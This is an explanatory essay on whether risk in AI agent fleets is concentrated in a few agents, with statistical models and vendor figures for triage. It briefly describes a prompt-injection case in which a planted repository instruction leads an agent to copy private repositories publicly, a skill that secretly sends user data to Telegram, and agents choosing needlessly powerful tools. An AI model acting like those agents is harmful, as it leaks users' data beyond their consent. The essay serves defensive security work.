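# Is risk across deployed AI agent fleets heavy-tailed, and how should triage follow?

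## Agents, permissions and what it means for risk to be heavy-tailed

An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal and works out its own steps, using tools that let it act, such as by running code, changing records or sending messages. Companies run agents alongside their ordinary software, and the security teams responsible for them rarely have time to examine each one. The teams have to decide which agents get scarce review effort first, and how much, which security staff call triage. A team with 1,000 agents might have time for only thirty close reviews this quarter. If a few agents carry most of the risk and the team can recognise them, those reviews may deal with most of it. If every agent carries about the same risk, thirty reviews deal with 3% of the total whichever agents the team picks, and it would do better to spend the hours on limits that apply to all 1,000 at once.

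The choice becomes more pressing as the fleet grows, where a fleet means all the agents running in one organisation, including any its security team doesn't know about. Published fleet sizes differ about a thousandfold. *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027*, a 2026 report from Salesforce, which sells agents, gives an average of 12 per organisation, few enough to review them all. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a Fortune 500 company that had approved 300 agents and then found 18,000 on its employees' machines. That figure comes from CrowdStrike, whose president cited it when launching the product that counted them. The two figures also measure different things, since Salesforce's is based on what organisations report using and CrowdStrike's includes coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor.

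The number of agents counted also depends on the definition. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) define agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision. Their project excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, but security vendors often count some of these as agents.

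### How agents get their permissions

A permission is a right to perform an operation on a resource, such as reading a customer's record or deleting a file. People, programs and agents all hold permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes the permission from the grant, the policy decision that confers it, and from the credential, the key or token that lets the holder use it. The credential matters a good deal for agents because they often use one that belongs to someone else.

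Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, a report from a company that sells agent security, sorts the agents found in companies into three kinds.

Chat assistants connected to company data are the easiest agents to build. An employee in sales or personnel can build one without writing code, inside a product such as Microsoft Copilot or OpenAI's custom GPTs, and connect it to documents or the sales database. The connection typically uses a fixed key or an access token, which may belong to an identity that several people or programs share. The builder decides who else may use the assistant, and those people can use everything the key or token gives access to. Token Security's example is a sales manager who builds an assistant with an administrator's key and shares it with the whole sales department. The assistant will also answer questions about files the builder uploads, even for people who don't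 have permission to open the originals.

Agents on employees' machines, mostly coding assistants so far, have no identity of their own. They use the employee's login and network position, so the systems they reach log their actions as the employee's. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said at CrowdStrike's launch that an agent's scope should never exceed that of the person operating it, as Columbus reported. That limit is sensible but loose, because a person's permissions cover a whole job and the agent usually has one task.

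Agents that run as cloud services start in response to an event, such as a customer's email or a scheduled time. They have no human login to borrow, so engineers have to create a machine identity (also called a non-human identity), which is an account, key or token used by software rather than a person. In principle this is the tidiest arrangement, because engineers can limit the account's permissions and change its keys. But one agent often hands work to others under the same account, and Token Security points out that each of them then gets the full set of permissions.

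All three routes tend to give an agent more access than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to the code-hosting site GitHub with a common type of token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two of those tools, both read-only. Attackers exploit the extra access. In a reported case, somebody planted an instruction in a public repository, and an agent that read it could be steered into copying its user's private repositories to a public location. This technique is called prompt injection, and it works by placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as if its user had written it.

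The old remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program should get only the permissions its job requires. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to apply this rule to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

Even a complete list of permissions understates what an agent can do. Its reach, or "blast radius", is everything it could read, change or trigger, directly or through other agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government security agencies, gives a hypothetical example of a procurement agent. A company gives the agent access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool in its workflow, one that would have been rated low-risk if reviewed alone,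 can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts through a trusted identity.

### Risk, and four things people measure in its place

An agent's risk is the chance that it causes a harmful event in some period, multiplied by the consequence if it does. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $5 million loss has an expected loss of $5,000 a year, and so does one with a 1-in-10 yearly chance of causing a $50,000 loss. A team that looked at permissions alone would probably notice only the first agent.

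The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". Privileges limit how much harm an agent can do, but they don't determine how likely that harm is. Token Security's rule of thumb, that risk is access times autonomy, is closer to the full definition. Autonomy here means how far the agent can act without a human's approval. It is a rough stand-in for the chance of harm, because an agent that works unattended on clean internal data may be safer than a supervised one that reads mail from strangers all day.

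Nobody observes risk directly, so security teams rely on one or more of four other quantities, each with its own distribution across the fleet. Vendors easily switch between these quantities in their reports.

The team can read the permissions held by every agent it knows about from configuration files, even for agents that have never run. A raw count of permissions is a poor guide to risk. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting a right to read as 1, to write as 3 and to administer as 9, but say that even this leaves out how confidential the data is. Combinations also matter, because an agent may need only three permissions to leak private data if they let it see the data, take in untrusted text and send information outside.

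Counts of *risky actions taken* come from telemetry, the records that running systems collect automatically, and depend on somebody's definition of "risky". Ranking agents by these counts can give quite a different order from ranking them by permissions, because most permissions go unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used 1% of their permissions. An agent with narrow permissions can still rank first by risky actions if it is busy.

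*Incidents suffered* are harmful events that investigators have traced to an agent. They are closer to what the team cares about, but they are so rare that they give a misleading picture of how concentrated risk is. If 1,000 agents had exactly equal risk and five of them had one incident each in a year, 0.5% of the fleet would account for 100% of the incidents, even though those five agents were no more dangerous than the rest.

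When risk is measured by money or data lost, one event can outweigh hundreds of others. The best statistics are also on these losses, although they describe companies, not agents. In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) start from several earlier findings that cyber losses are heavy-tailed, and add that how heavy the tail appears depends on the estimation method.

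Concentration in one of these four does not carry over to the next. Permissions could be concentrated in ten agents that nobody ever attacks, while the losses come from other agents.

### Heavy tails and top shares

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. In an exponential distribution, each fixed step up the scale removes the same fraction of the remaining cases. If half the agents in a fleet with exponentially distributed risk exceed 10 units, a quarter exceed 20 and an eighth exceed 30, so extreme values quickly become very rare. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(λx), has no upper bound as x grows, for every positive λ. In a fleet with heavy-tailed risk, the few riskiest agents can account for most of the total risk.

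The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto. Above some minimum m, the chance of exceeding x is (m/x)^α, where α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the number of cases above it by four when α is 2, but only by about two when α is 1.1.

What a security team wants to know is the top share, the part of the total that the largest given fraction of cases holds. For a Pareto distribution it takes two steps. The top fraction p begins at the value where (m/x)^α equals p, which is x = m·p^(−1/α). The cases above any x hold a part (m/x)^(α−1) of the total. Substituting the first into the second gives

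top share = p^(1 − 1/α), for α above 1.

Newman derives the same result in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. When α is below 1, the average is infinite, and in a large enough population any top fraction, such as the top 1%, holds practically all of the total.

An exponential distribution gives the top fraction p a share of p(1 − ln p). A third candidate is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. With σ = 2, an agent one standard deviation above the middle of the fleet carries about seven times the risk of the middle one. The lognormal is heavy-tailed too, and its top 1% holds Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. For 1,000 agents the formulas give:

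| How risk is distributed | Share of the top 1% (10 agents) | Share of the top 3% (30 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| All agents equal | 1% | 3% |
| Exponential | 5.6% | 14% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 17% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 31% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 55% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 66% | 73% |

So thirty perfectly chosen reviews could cover between a seventh and nearly three quarters of the risk, even excluding the case where all agents are equally risky.

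Knowing that risk is heavy-tailed is not enough to tell how concentrated it is. A Pareto distribution with α = 3 is heavy-tailed, yet its top 1% holds 4.6% of the total, less than in the exponential, which is not heavy-tailed. This is possible because the definition concerns only how fast the far end of the distribution thins out. A heavy tail does not imply the 80/20 rule either. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) gives the condition for a top fraction f to hold exactly 1 − f of the total, and for f = 20% only an α of about 1.16 satisfies it. If risk follows a Pareto distribution, then, saying that 20% of agents carry 80% of it implies that the top 1% carry about 53%.

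Sources define α differently, so a published exponent may need converting before it goes into the formula above. The physicist Newman uses α for the exponent of the probability density, not of the probability of exceeding x, which makes his exponents larger by one. His 2.1 for American wealth is therefore a tail exponent of 1.1. With 1.1, the formula gives the richest 1% a 66% share of wealth, whereas entering 2.1 would wrongly give 9%.

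The formula also describes an unlimited population, so it can mislead when applied to a single fleet. When α is close to 1, much of the total comes from values so rare that a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of them. In a fleet of 1,000 agents whose risks are drawn from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, the top ten agents will usually account for less than half of the risk, but occasionally for nearly all of it. A modest top share in one company's data is therefore weak evidence against a very heavy tail.

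### Why a Pareto and a lognormal are hard to tell apart

The density of a Pareto distribution is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. A lognormal's is a curve, but with σ = 2 its slope steepens by only about 0.6 for each tenfold rise in x, which is too gentle a bend to see in a few dozen scattered points.

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested how hard it is to tell a power law (the family to which the Pareto belongs) from other distributions. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight on the logarithmic plot. With samples of 100 or fewer, their formal test typically failed to reject the power law for any of the three. They also tested 24 real data sets that others had claimed were power laws, including city populations, wars and blackouts.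 The power law remained plausible in 17, but the lognormal remained plausible in all except one, and only the frequencies of words in English text made a truly convincing power law.

Estimates of a top share can differ widely, as they do for the wealth of the richest Americans in 2003. Newman's earlier paper put the tail exponent at 1.09, which implies that the top 1% of people in the tail hold 68% of its wealth. Clauset and colleagues fitted the same kind of data with a different cut-off and got 1.3, which implies 35%. They also found that a power law did not fit those data. A security team with 1,000 agents, of which perhaps fifty are far out in the tail, can't estimate its top share any more reliably.

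The choice between a lognormal and a Pareto distribution matters more for some uses than others. A lognormal with σ = 2 and a Pareto with α = 1.27 both give the top 1% of agents 37% of the risk, so a team choosing agents to review can ignore the difference. But the top 0.1% hold 14% of the risk under the lognormal and 23% under the Pareto. Anyone estimating how bad the worst event could be, beyond anything yet seen, has to choose between them, and Clauset and colleagues warn that such extrapolations can differ enormously even when the data cannot show which curve fits better.

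There is some reason to expect agent risk to look more like a lognormal, because risk is a product and multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a lognormal. Suppose, for illustration, that chance and consequence each follow a lognormal in which the top 1% of agents account for 18% of the total. If the two are independent, the top 1% of agents by risk account for 37% of total risk. If dangerous permissions tend to go with a high chance of misuse, with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms, the share rises to 55%. If companies already supervise their most powerful agents more closely, and the correlation is −0.5, the share is 18%.

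In the independent case, where powerful agents are no more likely to go wrong than others, the ten agents with the largest possible consequences are mostly not the ten riskiest. A team that chose ten agents by consequence alone would cover only 18% of the total risk, half of what the best choice of ten would cover. For triage, whether powerful agents are more likely to go wrong is as important as how unequal their permissions are.

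### The heavy tail and the long tail

The heavy tail is the few agents with extreme risk, while the long tail is the many agents that a review would rate low-risk individually, such as the meeting summariser, the forgotten chatbot and the script that files expense claims. Both can matter in the same company. If risk follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the ten riskiest agents in a fleet of 1,000 each carry, on average, about eleven times as much risk as each of the others, but the other 990 together hold 90% of the total.

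Security specialists take three positions on where to look first. Some hold that a few agents with broad permissions or access to sensitive data account for most of a fleet's risk, and that review effort should go to them. Others hold that agents rated low-risk matter as much, because they are so numerous and get so little attention. A third group holds that the danger lies in the connections between agents, and that reviewers will miss it if they rate each agent by itself.

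## The case that a few powerful agents carry most of the risk

Most people who hold that a few powerful agents carry most of the risk work in identity security, which tracks what each account in a company can do. They dealt with unequal permissions in older software for years before agents arrived. Veza, which sells tools for tracking permissions, wrote in a December 2025 post, *Identity Is the New Control Plane*, that it was surprised by "how concentrated" the power of machine identities had become. It says that a very small percentage of these identities have most of the access to critical cloud systems, and that companies often supervise those few the least. Based on the post, NHI Mgmt Group, which runs training on machine identities, recommends that triage start with the few identities that have disproportionate access.

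### The analogy with privileged accounts

An ordinary account lets an employee open the files and programs the job requires. A privileged account, such as a system administrator's, can create other accounts, change security settings and read nearly everything. Someone who steals an administrator's password may therefore get everybody's files instead of one employee's. Security teams keep privileged accounts under separate and much stricter control. They record what the holders do and try to grant the extra rights for a single task rather than permanently.

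Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Agents* (2025) applies the same reasoning to agents, which it calls "privileged machine identities", and recommends the same controls. In SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year* (2026), Wendi Whitmore, the company's chief security intelligence officer, describes a "superuser problem" in which agents gain wide access without proper oversight.

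The analogy has a lot in its favour. An agent that can only read the canteen menu can't cause a $5 million loss by itself, however badly it behaves. A team can also rank its known agents by permissions on the first day, and controls for the highest-ranked agents already exist.

But Palo Alto Networks describes agents in general as privileged, and privilege can help in choosing thirty agents out of 1,000 only if few agents have much of it. In the company's *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 security decision-makers, respondents estimated that on average 40% of their agents have access to organisational data, which can include financial and customer records. That would be 400 agents in a fleet of 1,000, so "can reach sensitive data" is too loose a test for picking out the most powerful ones. A few agents could still be far more powerful than the rest, because access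 to some company data is a much lower bar than administrator rights.

The analogy also assumes that an agent has its own account, as older automated services usually do, but many agents don't. Of the agents Token Security found at its customers, 68.6% run on employees' machines with the employees' credentials. Okta's *What CISOs need to know about AI agent runtime security* describes a "maker identity problem" in which agents built on platforms such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio inherit the standing access of whoever created them. Palo Alto Networks expects such borrowed access to cover "only a narrow slice of use cases" as agents become more autonomous and run more like cloud services. That may turn out to be right, but Token Security counted agents that already exist.

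For agents that borrow an employee's access, statistics on service accounts are indirect evidence at best. The inequality of employees' own permissions matters more. A coding assistant on the laptop of the engineer who administers the customer database is a very powerful agent, and a team could find it by starting from a list of human administrators, but not from a list of machine identities.

### What Veza and Entro counted

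Among Veza's customers, 2,188 machine identities, about 0.01% of the total, control 80% of cloud resources, according to Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory*. Veza's own press release gives the same two percentages but applies the 80% to cloud *permissions*.

The two versions mean different things. If 0.01% of identities hold 80% of the permissions, the rest hold 20%. But several accounts can control the same database, so if 0.01% of identities control 80% of the resources, the other 99.99% might also control most of those resources. Only the permissions version gives the kind of top share used in the formula for Pareto distributions.

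Either version gives equal weight to everything it counts. Suppose a company's cloud holds 10,000 folders of old logs and one payroll database. An identity that controls every folder but not the database controls 99.99% of the resources, but almost nothing worth stealing.

A further problem is that Veza pooled many large companies. If 2,188 is 0.01%, the pool contains roughly 22 million machine identities, and differences between companies can look like differences between identities. For example, a pool could contain 100 companies with 1,000 identities each, where every identity controls the same amount as the others in its company. If one company has 400 times the resources of each of the others, its 1,000 identities make up 1% of the pool and control 80% of the resources, even though control is equal within every company. Taleb and Douady (2014) show in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation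 Biases of Quantile Contributions* that combining two populations generally tends to produce a higher top share than the weighted average of their separate top shares. Veza says that it "normalized" its findings across customers, which might remove some of the effect, but its release doesn't describe the adjustment.

Entro Security, another company that sells protection for machine identities, reports that 5.5% of its customers' machine identities in Amazon's cloud have administrator privileges, often by default (Cabra, 2025, *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*). Cabra thinks the proportion is probably higher elsewhere, because companies that buy Entro's product already take the problem seriously.

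This is a count of powerful identities and doesn't give their share of any total, so it can't be converted into a tail exponent. It is still useful for triage, because a company with 1,000 such identities would have 55 administrators. That is nearly twice as many as a team with thirty reviews could examine, and ranking them by permissions would barely distinguish them. Power also seems unlikely to be confined to one identity in 10,000 if one in twenty is an administrator. The two vendors have different customers, and Entro's percentage covers only Amazon's cloud, but the simplest way to reconcile their figures is that many of Veza's 2,188 identities are administrators at its largest customers.

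The vendors also disagree about what counts as a machine identity. Help Net Security gives Veza's ratio as 17 machine identities per human user, while Cabra gives Entro's as 144. Counting more tokens or certificates with trivial permissions lowers the percentage of identities that are powerful, even though no identity's permissions change.

### What Proofpoint and LayerX counted

The other figures that supporters cite measure what people did rather than what their accounts were allowed to do. Proofpoint's *The 2025 Data Security Landscape* (2025) reports that on average 1% of users are responsible for 76% of data loss events. Its *The 2024 Data Loss Landscape* (2024) put the share at 88% "for most organizations". Proofpoint sells software that detects data leaks, and both figures come from that software's records at its customers. Both appear to describe concentration inside a typical company,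 which makes them better evidence than Veza's figures for a team protecting one fleet.

What counts as an event is less clear. The 2024 edition uses "data loss events" and "alerts" interchangeably for the 88%, and an alert means only that someone triggered a rule. The rule customers configured most often was for copying files to a USB drive. An employee whose job involves USB drives could trigger it every day without losing any data.

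Misdirected emails, another kind of leak in the 2024 edition, are spread much more evenly across users. About a third of users sent about two emails a year to the wrong person, which comes to some 3,400 emails in a company of 5,000. If each of those users sent exactly two, the top 1% of staff would account for only 3% of the misdirected emails. Some of those emails carried sensitive data, so the company can appear to have a few dangerous users or many careless ones, depending on which kind of leak someone counts.

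Proofpoint adds that the 1% is likely to include different people from month to month. If the group changed completely every month, 12% of the staff would be in it at some point during a year, and last month's ranking would be a poor guide to whom to review this month. The company also warns that the remaining 12% of alerts can matter a lot, since an insider who steals documents slowly does so to avoid notice.

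LayerX, which sells security software for web browsers, extends the argument to AI in *AI Risk Isn’t Distributed Evenly. Neither Should Your Security Strategy Be*, claiming that a small group of "power users" accounts for a disproportionate share of AI risk. In the supporting data, from LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), the median user had 12 conversations with AI tools, the average was 36, and the top 5% had at least 144 each. The top 5% therefore had at least a fifth of all conversations.

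Use is a rough proxy for risk, though. LayerX found sensitive data in 6.48% of conversations, but it breaks that rate down by product, not by user. The rate was 3.65% for Microsoft's workplace version of Copilot and 12.63% for DeepSeek, so somebody with 100 Copilot conversations would expose less, on average, than somebody with 30 DeepSeek conversations. The report's closest figure to a measure of agent use is that only 0.16% of users had connected an AI tool to company applications such as SharePoint or GitHub, with an average of 4.5 connections each. By that measure, the group worth watching is tiny, but it may not be the people who chat the most.

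### What the figures would mean under a Pareto law

A top share can be turned into a tail exponent by solving the formula for α. If the top fraction p holds a share s, then

α = 1 / (1 − ln s / ln p).

For Veza, ln 0.8 / ln 0.0001 is 0.024, which gives an α of about 1.02. The table also shows what each exponent would imply for other fractions of the same population.

| Reported figure | α | Implied share of the top 1% | Implied share of the top 0.1% |
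|---|---|---|---|
| Veza: 0.01% hold 80% of cloud permissions | 1.02 | 89% | 85% |
| Proofpoint, 2024: 1% cause 88% of alerts | 1.03 | 88% | 83% |
| Proofpoint, 2025: 1% cause 76% of events | 1.06 | 76% | 66% |

These distributions have very heavy tails. If agent risk were distributed the same way, it seems a team that could identify its ten riskiest agents could focus almost entirely on them.

That conclusion doesn't apply to a single fleet, even if the law is right, because a fleet of 1,000 agents will rarely include the most extreme values. With Veza's exponent, the top ten would typically hold around 40% of the total, not 89%. Taleb and Douady show that measured top shares are biased downward for this reason and rise with population size. A vendor with 22 million identities can therefore see far more concentration than any of its customers will.

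The Pareto law is also an assumption. A Pareto distribution has one adjustable exponent, so it can be fitted to any single top share, but so can nearly any other skewed distribution. Suppose 100 people in a company of 10,000 cause 76% of the events, as in Proofpoint's 2025 figure. Under a Pareto law, the worst ten people cause 66% of the events. Under a lognormal that matches the same figure (σ about 3.0), they cause 48%. If the company has two kinds of employee, 100 who each cause the same large number of events and 9,900 who each cause the same small number, the worst ten cause 7.6%. The team would be right to concentrate on ten people under the Pareto law, but badly wrong to do so if there were only two kinds of employee.

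LayerX reports a median of 12 conversations per user, an average of 36, and a top-5% threshold of 144, which is enough for a rough check of the distribution's shape. A Pareto distribution fitted to the median and average puts the top-5% threshold at about 77, just over half the observed figure. A lognormal fitted to the median and the threshold has a σ of about 1.5 and predicts an average of 38, close to the reported 36. Under that lognormal, the top 1% of users account for 21% of all conversations. Three figures can't rule out a Pareto tail that begins above 144, but over the range LayerX describes, AI use looks lognormal and much less concentrated than the exponents in the table suggest.

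### Why a product is more skewed than its parts

Supporters also have an argument that doesn't depend on these counts. An agent does serious harm when it can reach something valuable, nobody checks its actions, and it reads text that an attacker could have written. If risk is roughly the product of access, autonomy and exposure to untrusted input, the few agents that score high on all three will be far riskier than the rest, even if agents differ only moderately on each factor. Token Security's rule of thumb multiplies just the first two, access and autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, makes a similar point about "toxic combinations". Its example is an agent with no owner, excessive privileges and no activity logs, which it treats as a single weakness. It advises teams to fix the worst combinations first instead of handling each gap separately.

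Suppose that in a fleet of 1,000 agents, 100 score 10 for access and the other 900 score 1. If access were all that mattered, the thirty riskiest agents would carry 16% of the total risk. If autonomy varies in the same way, independently of access, and the two scores multiply, ten agents score 100 and the top thirty carry 33%. With exposure as a third such factor, one agent scores 1,000, 27 score 100, 243 score 10 and 729 score 1. The top thirty then carry 54% of the risk, more than three times the share under access alone.

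The result depends on the scores, which are invented. If "high" meant 3 instead of 10, the top thirty would hold only 16% even with all three factors. The result depends just as much on whether the factors are independent. Token Security calls access and autonomy "two independent factors". They are distinct, but whoever deploys an agent chooses both, and a careful owner will withhold autonomy from an agent with a lot of access.

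| How high scores are distributed (100 agents high on each factor) | Total risk | Share of the 30 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 6,859 | 54% |
| No agent high on both access and autonomy; exposure independent | 5,320 | 39% |
| No agent high on more than one factor | 3,700 | 8% |
| The same 100 agents high on all three | 100,900 | 30% |

Careful owners reduce both total risk and its concentration. In the third row, thirty reviews would achieve very little, because 300 agents share the top score. The last row is the most worrying. Its total risk is nearly fifteen times as large as in the first row, and 100 agents account for 99% of it. Thirty reviews still cover only 30% of the risk, because the team can't review all 100 agents and the scores don't distinguish between them.

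Companies might lean either way. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend starting agents on lower-risk tasks. A company that followed this guidance would be closer to the second or third row. Token Security describes habits that push the other way. Employees give the agents on their machines broad access to make them more useful, then tire of approving each step and let the agent approve everything. Agents that run as cloud services act without human approval unless an engineer builds it in, and they are often the only ones that handle messages from outside the company, so autonomy and exposure are likely to go together in these agents.

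Multiplying access by autonomy also overstates how much protection supervision gives. In the example, an agent with high access and low autonomy has a tenth of the risk of one that is high on both. But Token Security points out that human approval doesn't protect against a stolen credential or excessive permissions. A thief who copies an agent's key can use it without going through the approval step. Low autonomy doesn't reduce the risk of that kind of attack, so the privileged-account view, which looks at permissions alone, is more accurate there than multiplication.

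### What the view predicts

If the concentration view is right, telemetry should show that the top 1% of agents within individual companies hold far more than the 5.6% of access they would have under an exponential distribution, even after each permission is weighted by the value of what it opens. High access should also coincide with high autonomy at least as often as it would by chance. In a fleet of 1,000 agents where a tenth have high access and a tenth have high autonomy, at least ten should have both. A much smaller number would suggest that owners are already limiting the autonomy of their most powerful agents.

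The view also predicts that if a reviewer had ranked agents by risk based on their permissions, most of the agents that caused serious losses a month later would have been near the top. If most serious losses began with agents far down the ranking, that would be strong evidence against using permissions for triage, however unequal those permissions are.

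## The case that the many low-rated agents matter as much

The opposing view is that serious losses often begin with low-rated agents. Its supporters argue that access to sensitive systems is too common for a ranking to single out a dangerous few, that attackers look for accounts nobody watches, and that some low ratings are wrong.

Low-rated agents can matter as much even when a few agents hold most of the risk. In the earlier lognormal fleet (σ = 2), the thirty riskiest agents account for 55% of the risk. Once a company has supervised those thirty closely enough to remove four fifths of their risk, the other 970 account for 80% of what remains. The company would then gain little by reviewing the same thirty again, though by Veza's account many companies haven't reached that point.

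### Sensitive connections and dormant agents

The best figures for this view come from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that 70% of the agents were connected to at least one product that Arrakis classes as sensitive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 would have 700 such agents, and thirty reviews would cover about 4% of them.

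The class is broad, though. It includes cloud storage, marketing platforms and AI services, so an agent that only sends text to an outside language model could fall into it. Like Palo Alto Networks' 40%, the figure shows that sensitive access is too loose a test for choosing thirty agents, but it doesn't show that the 700 are similarly dangerous. Arrakis also reports that 99.4% of these agents had no verified data loss prevention (software that stops sensitive data from leaving) on the sensitive connection, but a company may filter outgoing data elsewhere on its network.

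The more worrying findings are about agents that nobody seems to use any more. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, says that when an agent falls out of use, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". Some of these agents may be working as intended, since one that prepares a quarterly report sits idle for about 90 days between runs, but a quarterly schedule doesn't explain the 44% that had not run for 180 days.

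An idle agent is more dangerous if an outsider can start it. Many agents start when a message arrives at a particular web address, called a webhook. If the webhook is signed, the sender has to attach a cryptographic code that proves where the message came from. If it is unsigned, anyone who knows the address may be able to make the agent run. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook that worked from outside the company, which gives

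0.76 × 0.25 = 0.19.

So roughly 19% of enabled agents were both dormant and startable from outside. A Japanese summary, 三村 (2026), *AIエージェントの76％が60日以上未稼働、認証情報は有効なまま 休眠状態の24％は外部Webhookで起動可能*, puts the share of dormant agents that an external webhook can start at 24% rather than a quarter, which lowers the result to 18%. The result is 11% if only agents idle for 180 days count as abandoned and the same proportion of them have unsigned webhooks.

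Arrakis found at least one unsecured trigger on 22.9% of all the agents it examined. This category is wider than unsigned webhooks because it also includes triggers that accept the same message twice. If both percentages describe the same population, dormant agents account for 18 or 19 of the 22.9 points. That leaves 4 or 5 points for agents in regular use, which make up 24% of the fleet, so at most about a fifth of those had an unsigned webhook. Individually, dormant agents were only a little more exposed than agents in regular use. They had at least four fifths of the unsigned webhooks mainly because there were three times as many of them, which is what someone worried about the long tail would expect.

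An outsider who starts an agent makes it act with its stored access, but how much the outsider gains depends on what the agent does. If it emails a sales summary to the sales manager every time it runs, the outsider can only fill up the manager's inbox. If it looks up whichever customer a message names and sends back the record, the outsider can copy the database one customer at a time. If sensitive connections are as common among the 190 dormant, startable agents as in the rest of the fleet, about 133 of them have one, but the published percentages are consistent with any number from none to all 190.

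Exposure to hostile text also looks common. Independent researchers assessed 100 commercial and publicly available agents and found that nearly all had the features that would let a single hostile document take them over (reported in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, 2026). These were 100 different products, so the result doesn't show how exposure varies within one company's fleet, where customers may have switched some features off.

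The argument that a product is more skewed than its parts is much weaker if nearly every agent has sensitive access and reads untrusted text. In the earlier example with access and autonomy, where a tenth of the agents scored high on each, the thirty riskiest agents accounted for 33% of the total risk. If 700 agents score 10 for access and nothing else changes, 70 agents share the top score, and reviewing thirty of them covers 22% of the total. Total risk is also nearly four times as high. Adding exposure as a third factor doesn't make risk more concentrated if every agent scores the same on it.

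### Excess permission and great permission

Research on over-privilege, meaning breaches of the least-privilege rule, also supports this view, though indirectly. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found over-privilege in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows. These workflows are scripts that run automatically, for example when a programmer submits new code, so the study concerns ordinary automation rather than AI agents.

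Agents may add to the problem by choosing powerful tools when weaker ones would do. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents made that choice more than 30% of the time. People don't reliably stop them, either. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to what agents do with their excess access. It studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to teach an agent a new job. One skill was supposed to record a user's working sessions and chart them. It also contained instructions for the agent to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram, along with details of the user's computer and the commands typed on it.

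To find such cases, their software maps every action in a skill and writes realistic requests that would lead to each suspicious action. It then runs the skill twice, once as published and once with that action removed. The software counts the action as over-privileged if a language model judges that the user's request didn't authorise it or that the job still got done without it. By this test, 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces (9.6%) were over-privileged.

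That rate is probably too high. Wu and colleagues tested the software on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged. It scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. With 100 skills of each kind, that score implies five missed cases and six false alarms. If the software also raised false alarms on 6% of the harmless skills in the marketplaces, about 3,900 of the 6,590 skills it flagged would be mistakes, and the true rate would be about 4%. The false-alarm rate may be lower outside the test, but even a low one can inflate the estimate considerably when most skills are harmless.

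The gap between 99.8% and 9.6% may partly reflect what each figure measures. The workflow figure of 99.8% concerns permissions that programs hold, whereas SkillScope's 9.6% concerns actions that a skill performs beyond its task. Nearly all programs may hold excess permissions, while a much smaller fraction use them.

Neither percentage measures potential harm. Excess permission is how much more an agent can do than its job requires, not how much it can do in total. If each right to read counts as 1, an agent that can read ten folders but needs only one has an excess of 9. A payroll agent that needs its administrator rights over the salary database has an excess of zero, yet it is clearly the more dangerous of the two.

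A fleet in which every agent is over-privileged could therefore still have nearly all its risk in ten agents. The studies are still useful for choosing remedies, because a company can remove excess permission without stopping any agent from doing its job, often through a default setting that applies to the whole fleet. The payroll agent needs its permissions, so somebody has to review and monitor it. If excess is nearly universal, a team that spends all its time on thirty agents is missing an easy improvement to the other 970.

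### Break-ins through forgotten accounts

An attacker needs only one way in, so the number of agents matters. Suppose each of the 190 dormant agents that outsiders can start gives attackers a 1% chance per year of getting in. If the chances are independent, attackers have an 85% chance each year of getting in through at least one. For ten powerful agents with the same 1% chance each, the figure is about 10%. The ten would still carry more risk than the 190 if a break-in through one of them did more than 19 times as much harm, which is quite possible when harm is heavy-tailed.

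Two well-documented break-ins began with neglected accounts. Neither involved an AI agent, but like dormant agents, the accounts still worked and nobody was paying attention to them.

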